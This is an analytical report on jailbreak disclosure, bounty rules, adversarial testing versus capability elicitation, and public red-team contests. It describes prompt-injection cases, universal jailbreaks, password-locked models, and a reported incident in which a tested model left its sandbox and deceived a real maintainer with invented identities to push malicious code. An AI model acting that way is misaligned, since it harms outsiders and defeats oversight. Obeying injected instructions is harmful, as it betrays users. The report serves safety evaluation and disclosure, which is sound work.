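The most dependable repairs change the software around the model. In July 2026 Willison described an attack, found by Ayush Paul, in which a hostile website could extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude through its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow links in the pages it fetched. Ordinary code enforces that limit, so rewording the attack does not help. Microsoft had a harder problem with its Copilot assistant, which has to read documents to do its job. Håkon Måløy reported that hidden instructions in a Word document could get Copilot to copy them into new documents, and after 144 days Microsoft had no remedy for the whole class of attack.

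Jailbreaks are even harder to repair this way, because a chatbot has to read what its user types. A developer can block an entire subject, as Anthropic nearly did with biology when it launched Fable 5, but that also blocks legitimate users. Anthropic's draft severity scale includes jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and "will take a long time to patch".

Companies that host their own models can at least watch for new attacks across all their users and respond quickly. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, listed rapid response among the protections for its Atlas browser in October 2025. Willison approved because a quick response should leave a new attack little time to spread, but he noted that it comes too late for the first people attacked. A company's claim that it has "patched" an attack is informative only if it says whether it tested the reported prompt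 alone, reworded versions of it, or new attempts by someone trying to get around the fix.

### Who accepts a jailbreak report

In conventional security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it a few months to prepare a fix and then publishes, a custom called coordinated disclosure. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports to affected companies and helped arrange the timing. Many companies also pay bounties. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI reserves its new maximum for exceptional critical findings.

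AI developers have only partly copied these customs for jailbreaks. The table is based on the companies' published rules and on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 survey.

| Developer and channel | Jailbreak reports | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Excluded | Takes third-party prompt injections and other safety problems |
| OpenAI, private campaigns | Accepted for selected harms, such as biological risks | Researchers apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
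| Anthropic, bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted | Researchers apply, sign an agreement and need consent to publish, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Accepted from anyone | No payment or non-disclosure agreement; researchers agree on timing before they publish |
| Google | Excluded | Users can send feedback through the product |
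| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Excluded from the bounty | Researchers can write to a safety email address |
| Meta | Excluded | The programme concentrates on conventional security flaws |

Bug bounty exclusions often depend on who the victim is. Under Google's (2023) rules, an injection counted if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account, but a jailbreak in the user's own session did not count. Google's later programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. SecurityWeek describes these as content-related issues, so the exclusion probably does not cover an injection that steals a victim's data.

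Developers have a reasonable motive for excluding most jailbreaks from bounty programmes. OpenAI gives the examples of a model that uses rude language or repeats information anyone could find with a search engine, and paying for such reports would attract thousands of them. But the same exclusion covers a jailbreak that yields real help with a chemical weapon, unless a private campaign happens to be open. Google says it excludes content problems because they need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". That may be true of fixing them, but it does not explain why researchers should have no dependable way to report them.

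Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found no way to describe a method of attack or to learn whether anyone had read the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Their account is not neutral, because both are campaigning for reform and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. The response to one email also does not show how xAI treats reports in general.

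They object most strongly to the non-disclosure agreements, which can prevent a researcher from ever publishing a finding and leave it unclear whether the researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Secrecy is easier to defend here than in conventional software, where publishing the details of a flaw is fairly safe once a patch has removed it. The details of a partly fixed jailbreak could help someone find the next version. That justifies withholding prompts and harmful outputs, but hardly justifies a ban on saying that the jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this compromise, under which researchers would keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential, could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

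Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks already comes close. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic created it after the US government intervened over Fable 5. Another explanation is that security researchers have long published software flaws, while specialists in biological weapons have no comparable tradition. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. No single developer controls this reporting route, but it depends on developers choosing to respond.

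## Adversarial testing and capability elicitation compared

Adversarial testing checks whether a model's safeguards hold against a specified attacker, while capability elicitation measures how well the model can do a task when testers help it do its best. A jailbreak report shows that someone got past the safeguards, but it seldom shows how much the model could then do for that person, because measuring that requires capability elicitation.

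Adversarial testing and capability elicitation can easily be confused, since in either one an expert may spend days asking a model for help with something dangerous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates them by the decision that each informs. Tests of dangerous capabilities "assess whether mitigations are necessary, while red teaming assesses their sufficiency". For example, a developer needs safeguards against helping with a weapon only if the model is capable enough to help, and red teaming then tests whether those safeguards work. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) also classifies methods of evaluation by the questions they can answer. This is more reliable than classifying them by name, because organisations give the same name to tests with different purposes.

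### How the procedures differ

Adversarial testers need the version of the model that customers will use, because another version may refuse different requests. For elicitation, METR (2024), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, recommends using the best-performing version available and training it further to follow instructions and use tools. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners. Mythos 5 is therefore the better version for testing what the underlying model can do, and Fable 5 for testing what the public can get from it.

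Testers leave a model's safeguards on in adversarial testing, because the safeguards are what they are testing, but usually turn them off in capability elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disables developers' cyber classifiers, which block help with hacking, "to elicit a model's underlying capabilities", according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations.

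Both procedures need generous tools and time, which go to the attacker in adversarial testing and to the model in elicitation. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches how a developer could argue that its safeguards are good enough. In this example, the red team may use anything a novice attacker could, including other AI models, hired online workers, black markets and a cash budget. It should also have any description of the safeguards that the developer plans to publish. The team may search a set of dangerous requests for the easiest ones to fulfil.

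For elicitation, METR wants the model to have at least a command line, room to reason step by step and some way of keeping track of long tasks. Testers often limit how much text the model can use instead of how long it can run. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, it allowed up to 50 million tokens (word fragments) for each attempt at the harder security puzzles, twenty times the limit for the easier ones. Mythos Preview solved the expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. With a lower limit, it might have run out of tokens on puzzles it could solve.

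Adversarial testing needs people who are good at getting past safeguards, even when the attacker in the threat model is a beginner, because beginners can copy methods that experts have published. Elicitation needs both engineers who can improve the software around the model and specialists who can tell whether its answers are correct.

Researchers may also recruit beginners to measure how much a model helps them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one such trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. One group of novices worked on biosecurity tasks with several leading models, while a similar group had only ordinary internet search. The second group is essential because novices with a model may do well on tasks they could have managed without it.

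METR recommends running the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already well known. If that model scores far below expectations, the testers have probably made a mistake in the set-up. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Testers who cannot uncover an ability they know is there should not put much trust in their other negative results.

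An adversarial test does not need a human comparison group if it is meant only to show that a safeguard failed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team reports for rarely showing what a motivated person could accomplish with conventional tools such as web search. This criticism is fair when a report also claims that the failure was dangerous.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also objects that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. One success proves that a safeguard can fail, but the example safety case needs an estimate of how much effort each success takes, so its red team has to continue after the first one. When no attack succeeds, testers stop because they run out of time or money, and readers can't interpret the result without knowing how much of each the testers had.

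METR's stopping rule for elicitation is more elaborate. Testers practise on one set of tasks, where they identify the main causes of the model's failures and try to remove them. They may stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five causes if new types keep appearing. They then run the model on a separate set of tasks and declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically. METR had not carried out a full evaluation by these rules when it published them, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

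### Why elicitation often uses a version without refusals

METR divides a model's failures into three groups. "Spurious" failures have little to do with underlying ability and are easy to fix, such as when a software bug cuts off the instructions. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" are failures that testers could correct on one task, but the fix might cause problems on others. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious because a small amount of further training would probably remove them.

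Suppose a model refuses eight dangerous tasks out of ten and completes the other two. We learn almost nothing about its ability from the 20% score, since it never attempted most of the tasks. The score could also rise suddenly with no change in the model's underlying ability. A thief who copied the weights could train the refusals away, and a new jailbreak could have much the same effect for ordinary users.

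Under METR's rules, testers who find a spurious failure, such as a refusal, may remove its cause and rerun the task, correct the failure by hand and continue from there, or count the run as a success. Counting a refusal as a success can overstate what the model can do, because it might have failed if it had attempted the task. But when the purpose is to find out whether a model could be dangerous, overstating its abilities is a more cautious mistake than understating them.

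Outside researchers often don't have access to a version of the model without refusals, so they have to use jailbreaks to test what it can do. A good answer shows that the jailbreak got past the safeguards and that the model has the ability. After a refusal or a poor answer, researchers can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the jailbreak was too weak to bring it out.

### What success and failure mean

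The table shows what a reader can infer from each result.

| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing: an attack succeeds | The safeguards can fail against an attacker with those resources | Whether the reply would help anyone do harm |
| Adversarial testing: every attack fails | The safeguards held against that much effort | Whether a better attacker would succeed, and whether the model has the ability at all |
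| Capability elicitation: the model succeeds | The model can do the task under those conditions | Whether a user could get the same help from the released product |
| Capability elicitation: the model fails | The model did not do the task with that much help | Whether it could with better tools, more time or further training |

The less effort testers put into an attack or a task, the less its failure shows about the model. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer by understating its capabilities, and weak attacks do so by overstating the strength of its safeguards.

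In 2024, specialists at METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the abilities of OpenAI's model o1 in the time they had access to it. A little work on the software around the model had substantially improved its performance, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

The errors also compound, because an attacker needs both a capable model and a way past its safeguards. Suppose a model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a determined attacker can get past the safeguards on 20% of them. If the safeguards fail equally often on tasks the model can and can't do, the attacker gets real help with 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, of the tasks. Hurried testers might find that the model can do only 20% of the tasks and get past the safeguards on only 5%, which gives an estimate of 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. Their capability estimate is too low by a factor of three and their estimate of safeguard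 failures by a factor of four, so the combined estimate is too low by a factor of twelve.

Even with better elicitation, a negative result is not always reassuring. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes a common approach in which evaluators ask which lesser abilities would appear before a dangerous one, then design tasks to detect them. If a model shows the lesser abilities, the developer stops until it has taken sufficient precautions. This approach requires evaluators to anticipate the right danger and choose the right warning signs. The lesser abilities must also appear far enough ahead of the dangerous one for somebody to notice them and prevent it. A model could fail every task without deliberately underperforming and still be dangerous in a way that nobody had thought to test.

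Testers can also overestimate a model's capabilities or its vulnerability to attack. If a model saw the solutions to a set of tasks in training, a high score partly reflects memory. A grader may count a jailbreak as a success even though the reply was useless. But a developer that wants to release a model has less reason to overlook these mistakes, since they make the model look more dangerous, and it has a commercial reason to accept weak elicitation or a weak attack. METR therefore considers it evidence of gaming if testers discard or repeat some runs because of technical faults and the model's score ends up significantly lower.

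### One model with two reports

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model, Tern, could help an amateur sabotage a town's water supply.

For the elicitation test, engineers and waterworks specialists spend six weeks with a version of Tern that does not refuse. They connect it to a simulated control system and give it 40 tasks that an attacker would have to carry out. Tern completes 30. The developer's previous model completes five with the same help, and amateurs who have only a search engine complete two. The report concludes that Tern could help an amateur do most of what an attack requires and that the developer should not release it without strong safeguards.

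For the adversarial test, ten experienced testers spend a month with the version the developer intends to release, with its classifiers running. They play an amateur with some money, an internet connection and access to any published jailbreak. They try to get usable help with the same 40 tasks and succeed with one. The report concludes that the safeguards held well against this attacker, apart from one gap the developer should close. It makes no claim about better-equipped attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service.

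Together, the reports support a fairly clear policy. The developer can offer Tern through its own servers with the safeguards on, but it should protect the weights from theft and not publish them.

Suppose that both reports are titled "Red-team evaluation of Tern" and somebody mixes them up. A manager who wants to know how capable Tern is receives the adversarial report and reads that Tern helped with one task in 40. The manager concludes that Tern is too weak to be dangerous, so the company can drop the classifiers, which have been annoying legitimate engineers, and perhaps publish the weights. A regulator who wants to know whether the safeguards work receives the elicitation report, reads that testers got dangerous help with 30 tasks out of 40, and orders the company to withdraw the product because the safeguards seem to hardly work. Both figures are accurate, but both conclusions are wrong,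 because Tern is capable enough to need its safeguards and those safeguards work.

### One name for both

Organisations have often used one name for both kinds of test. A UK government paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit covered them under a heading that named two activities, "Model Evaluations and Red Teaming". In February 2024, the trade association techUK described red teaming at AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, as work in which experts "test its capabilities by trying to break its safeguards". Experts may well learn about a model's capabilities if they break its safeguards, but they learn nothing about its capabilities if they fail. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* avoids this problem by listing safeguards as a separate subject, with tests of their "strength and efficacy".

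Some of the early company red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied were partly elicitation, since the experts worked without guardrails. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is known mainly for measuring what new models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. AISI, by contrast, uses the label "Red Team" for its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a paper about safeguards rather than capabilities.

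AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a method of adversarial testing, or a framework for it, in five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which threat actors it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Red-teaming is one possible source of evidence. None of the steps measures how well the model could do a dangerous task without its safeguards, which AISI tests separately.

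The names were still being mixed in August 2026, when *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* said that expert red-teaming serves to "uncover weaknesses and elicit risky capabilities". Its example is Anthropic's red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.6, from which it concludes that the model can speed up research but cannot produce truly novel insights. That finding is about the model's ability, whereas someone told only that Opus 4.6 "went through red-teaming" might have expected to learn whether its safeguards held.

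Most readers meet such findings in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model and its tests. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, developers condense the work of in-house and external "red-team specialists" into these cards. Readers should therefore check which version of the model the specialists used for each result and whether its safeguards were on, since the section heading may not make this clear.

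Using one name for both kinds of testing causes less confusion when testers report the two results separately. Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI call all their work on cyber misuse "red team" work, but their graders score each conversation twice. They first judge how harmful the request was, without looking at the reply, and then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A working scanning tool is rated a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user had named a target.

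Oathout and colleagues call the second score "capability uplift", a name that could mislead. The score measures how much help the model gave, so a very capable model that refuses everything would score zero. To learn how much help the model could give, testers would have to remove the refusals and run the test again.

Using one broad name for adversarial testing and capability elicitation is defensible, since the same people often have the skills for both and a company may prefer one team to two. But that team can still report on each task separately. When Anthropic promised US government partners early access to its most capable models, it said that they could run capability evaluations "and test our guardrails", naming both tasks.

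### AISI's July 2026 test of Mythos 5

In July 2026 AISI ran a capability elicitation test whose most important result concerned neither capabilities nor safeguards. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs, 43 of them with Mythos 5. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents access to the open internet, to reflect what a capable human attacker could do.

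On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. They found that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the simulated network and was trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer and had sent deceptive messages to real people. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Across all 122 runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

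AISI had set out to measure Mythos 5's abilities, and the test did reveal something about them, but AISI had not anticipated that the model would deceive real people without being instructed to. That finding concerns the model's tendencies, and AISI (2026) went on to study it as a failure of alignment. It was not a jailbreak, because nobody had tried to get past the model's safeguards, and the test cannot show whether the missing classifiers would have stopped the behaviour. The model had not escaped either, since AISI had given it internet access.

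Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the disabled classifiers. He was more surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. He is right that these choices made the attacks possible, but they don't explain why the model attacked real targets in some runs when most runs stayed within the test. AISI found that a faulty prompt had led the agent in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it behaved the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

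A more serious possibility is that Mythos 5 took the people for part of the simulation, since it called them "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet connection. The researchers took the summary the model used to remember its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

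The replay makes an innocent mistake unlikely. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found concluded that the maintainer was simulated.

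They then designed a test for this third question, how often a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. They put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of samples, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

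A weak model can look well behaved or well guarded because it lacks the ability to complete an attack, so a low attack rate is not always evidence of restraint. When GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, its recorded reasoning mainly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's mainly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier.

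This kind of test can also make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The model may behave better because it recognises a test of its alignment, or attack because it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated and expects no real harm. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of samples, but newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether the newer models' lower attack rates reflect better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of samples that the results of its actions were fabricated.

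The original incident supports the narrow claim that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a hard security task with classifiers off and internet access on. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behavior is elsewhere, and the configuration it tested is not commercially available. It would still be wrong to dismiss the finding because the classifiers were off. The test showed what the model would try to do when nothing blocked it, and companies increasingly give such models long tasks without close supervision.

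AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. The network controls could weaken elicitation, because a model that cannot download a tool may fail a task that a real attacker would complete with that tool. AISI hopes to restrict the agents while keeping its capability tests as realistic as they need to be. It will now require staff to justify each request to give a model internet access.

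## Public contests and announced jailbreaks

Adversarial testing and capability elicitation usually happen in private, and outsiders learn only what the testers publish. A public demonstration is a contest or announcement that shows an audience a model failing. At an open event, anyone who attends can try to make a model fail. A paid or ranked challenge sets a condition for winning and offers money or a place on a leaderboard. Researchers on social media and companies that sell security products also announce jailbreaks, often within days of a model's launch, and they set their own rules.

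### The 2023 contest at DEF CON

The best-known open event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. Sven Cattell, founder of the conference's AI Village, recalls in its *Generative Red Team Recap* that the event nearly didn't happen. AI companies lost interest after ChatGPT's release, when many users were posting its failures and company lawyers saw the organisers as no different from those users. By the end of January the organisers had decided to cancel. Austin Carson of SeedAI, a non-profit that campaigns for wider access to AI, revived the plan, and the companies committed after the White House became involved. Under conditions added during the negotiations, players would not know whose model they were attacking, and formal disclosure of the findings would wait six months.

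According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part in the contest over two and a half days. They tested language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each person had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 tasks as they could. Judges awarded points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

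The organisers based the tasks on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles for protecting the public. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list the tasks and the number of conversations players had for each. The table shows eight of the tasks.

| Task | What the player had to get the model to do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Reveal a hidden card number | 2,350 |
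| Bad math | Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 |
| Network security | Make the player an administrator of a fictional company's network | 1,378 |
| Surveillance | Explain how to watch someone secretly | 1,114 |
| Geographic misinformation | Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 |
| Legal misinformation | Invent or misstate a US law | 435 |
| Multilingual inconsistencies | Do something harmful in another language that it would not do in English | 414 |
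| Overcorrection | Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 |

These failures have little in common. A wrong calculation is a mistake but not the failure of a safeguard, whereas a model that explains how to spy on someone has probably done something its maker tried to prevent. Players also attempted the credit card number task about twelve times as often as the overcorrection task.

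Players held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 that they believed had succeeded. Judges accepted 2,702 of these, or 42%, although the slides give the figure as 45.39%. ITPro Today reported success rates of 76% for bad math, 61% for invented geography and 45% for legal misinformation, and concluded that chatbots were hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into falsehoods. These rates exclude conversations that players gave up on. Accepted submissions made up only about 15% of all conversations, even though players were trying to make the model fail.

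Judges did not always agree on what counted as a failure. In one task, players tried to get a model to say that some groups of people are less valuable than others, and one player got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, some judges thought the model had described the profession's value to society, but Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the tasks, thought it had ranked people. In a rehearsal at Howard University, Cattell had been unable to grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background, and he concluded that final grades needed more than one judge.

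The models' anonymity limited what outsiders could learn about any company. Players told CyberScoop that some models were much better protected than others, and that at least one had few safeguards or none. According to the summary of the organisers' later report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, and others whole systems with extra layers of protection. The published conversations do not identify the company, so a reader cannot tell whether a failure came from a product that people were using. Cattell told CyberScoop at the time that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like".

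The organisers' report found that the approaches that worked best across the models were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. People tell a chatbot about their opinions and circumstances, much as a con artist would supply a false background, so they may unintentionally lead a model to say what they want to hear. This finding supports Microsoft's decision to have its testers play ordinary users as well as attackers.

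### What organisers and critics made of it

The strongest argument for the event was the range of people it brought in. Carlos Moreno, who helps run an arts and culture non-profit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, an important figure in Oklahoma's early history. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist segregation laws. A company's own testers might never have asked about him. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop, "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale".

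Gillespie and colleagues also credit the event with bringing together a wider range of perspectives than most company red teams have. But they warn that asking members of marginalised groups to explain their marginalisation to a company can become a mere transaction.

The organisers later judged the contest more harshly than they had at first. When it ended, their policy partner at the Wilson Center, a research institute, expected the data to reveal "unique threat surfaces". AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, written to introduce a later edition, acknowledges that the 2023 contest found no unknown flaws and gave no insight into how to improve the models. Moreno's example may have been new to the company concerned, but bias was already a known kind of failure.

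Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) report in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* that speakers at the closing session discussed whether "red-teaming" was the right name. They considered public participation perhaps the event's greatest success, but argued that a technical search for flaws could help with only one of the Blueprint's five principles, safe and effective systems. It could not, for example, give anyone the right to a human alternative. Blili-Hamelin worked for one of the event's partner organisations, so he had some inside knowledge.

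Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) conducted 26 interviews and visited three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They object that such events let the public test systems only after companies have built them. They also think the events teach people how to live with AI models and watch for their failures. This benefit does not depend on anyone finding a new flaw.

### Later editions and the demand for proof

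In August 2024 the organizers replaced the anonymous models with a single open one, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants submitted 200 reports of flaws. A flaw was behavior that departed from the model card, which describes what a model is for and how it should perform. CSET (2024) found this edition "less flashy and more procedural" than the first. Participants now had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

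Many participants submitted single jailbreaks anyway. McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer whose early reports the judges rejected because they showed only single jailbreaks. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for evidence of a systematic one. By the end of the first day, they had received so many jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them, since participants could mass-produce them. The engineer was frustrated again but learned to demonstrate general failures, and he left with $2,350.

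The software recorded every prompt and reply, so nobody could submit only the failures. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the data. The 2023 organisers had also collected whole conversations, but had not asked players to show how often a failure occurred.

The judges also found that their own set-up had made jailbreaks easier, which the participants did not know. A separate filter called WildGuard was supposed to stop harmful requests, but the organisers had connected it so that it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of issuing a guaranteed refusal itself. Some of the reported failures therefore reflected how the organisers had joined the two programs, and a test of either program alone could have missed them.

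Cattell was still dissatisfied. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, the conference's own report on 2024, included his essay in a chapter titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". He argued that the public cannot properly red-team a model while the documents describing what it should do are fragmentary and the tests behind them are inadequate. But he thought the hackers had written better tests for some security topics than the existing ones, and he wanted permanent programmes through which they could report flaws.

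For the third edition, planned for DEF CON in 2025, AI Village offered bounties for showing that a test itself was incomplete or wrong. It later moved this edition online and still describes it as upcoming. The village's August 2026 programme included a poster session in which researchers presented and defended 34 accepted projects on the security of AI agents.

The open format has also spread beyond DEF CON. In late 2024, Singapore's media regulator and Humane Intelligence, the non-profit Chowdhury co-founded, had more than 350 people in nine countries test four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Like Moreno's question about Oklahoma, such testing depends on local knowledge that a developer may lack.

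### Anthropic's eight questions

A developer that runs its own challenge can define success much more narrowly. Anthropic first paid outsiders to attack a prototype of its classifiers over two months. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. VentureBeat reported that most participants had tried to exploit the scoring. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the weakest component appeared to be "the evaluation protocol rather than the safeguards themselves".

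From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader checked whether each answer contained enough of the detail found in an answer from a model without safeguards. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that worked on all of them.

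Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly 11 hours per participant, compared with 50 minutes at DEF CON. Since 339 is also the number of people who passed the first question, the participant count seems to omit anyone who tried that question and failed.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. On 9 February Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed them all but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later Anthropic announced that one of the four entries, from a team of two, was a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the entrant had supplied parts of the last answer and made substantial changes for some other questions. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

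Willison had objected to the winning condition as soon as the challenge opened, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic chose the condition because someone trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps, which a universal jailbreak would provide. But a person who lacks only one piece of information does not need a universal jailbreak. The objection applies equally to the newer classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The paper reports that no attack in more than 1,700 hours of testing answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model, which does not rule out an attack that fully answered seven.

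The scoring also had faults. A website error let several people advance without jailbreaking the model, including Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous and prolific jailbreaker, so a screenshot of the final level would not have proved that someone had jailbroken it. The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results, and it rechecked the two people who had stopped one level short of the end.

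Anthropic argued that its test was easier for attackers than real life. The grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have investigated persistent attackers and updated its defenses. Both points are fair, but the test, like other adversarial tests, did not measure how much the answers would have helped anyone. The first question was about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent, and R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, answered it confidently when Willison tried it.

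Anthropic wrote the questions, supplied the grader and decided which jailbreaks were universal. To its credit, it also published a result that went against it. Other organisers have divided these jobs. The security company Gray Swan ran a challenge on AI agents with a prize pool of $171,800. Gray Swan says the UK's AI Security Institute helped calibrate the automated judging and reviewed contestants' appeals by hand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, but contestants who disagreed with a score could appeal to someone outside the industry.

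### Pliny's announcements about Fable 5 and other models

Announced jailbreaks rarely have a judge. In June 2026, Pliny announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after Anthropic released it. Amazon's researchers made a separate report before the US export controls.

Daily Security Review reported that an unnamed researcher claimed to have broken the model's safety controls with prompts alone. The timing suggests that the claim was Pliny's. Within days of the launch, Anthropic replied that the technique did not bypass the model's safety classifiers. Neither side fully disclosed the technical details, and no independent verification of either position was available when the article appeared.

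Both positions may be true, because Fable 5 has more than one safeguard. Suppose a prompt overcomes the model's trained refusal and the model starts to write a forbidden answer, but a classifier blocks it before the user can read it. It would be misleading to say that the user had jailbroken Fable 5 as a product, because the user obtained nothing. The developer should still want to know that the refusal failed, since only the classifier stopped the answer.

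The answer might instead reach the user because no classifier covers its subject. Anthropic could still say accurately that nobody had defeated its classifiers, but the user would have received an answer that refusal training, the only safeguard on that subject, was meant to prevent. That would be a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, although perhaps not a dangerous one. Anthropic's reply, as reported, fits both cases. A reader could tell them apart only by knowing what the user received and whether a classifier was supposed to block it.

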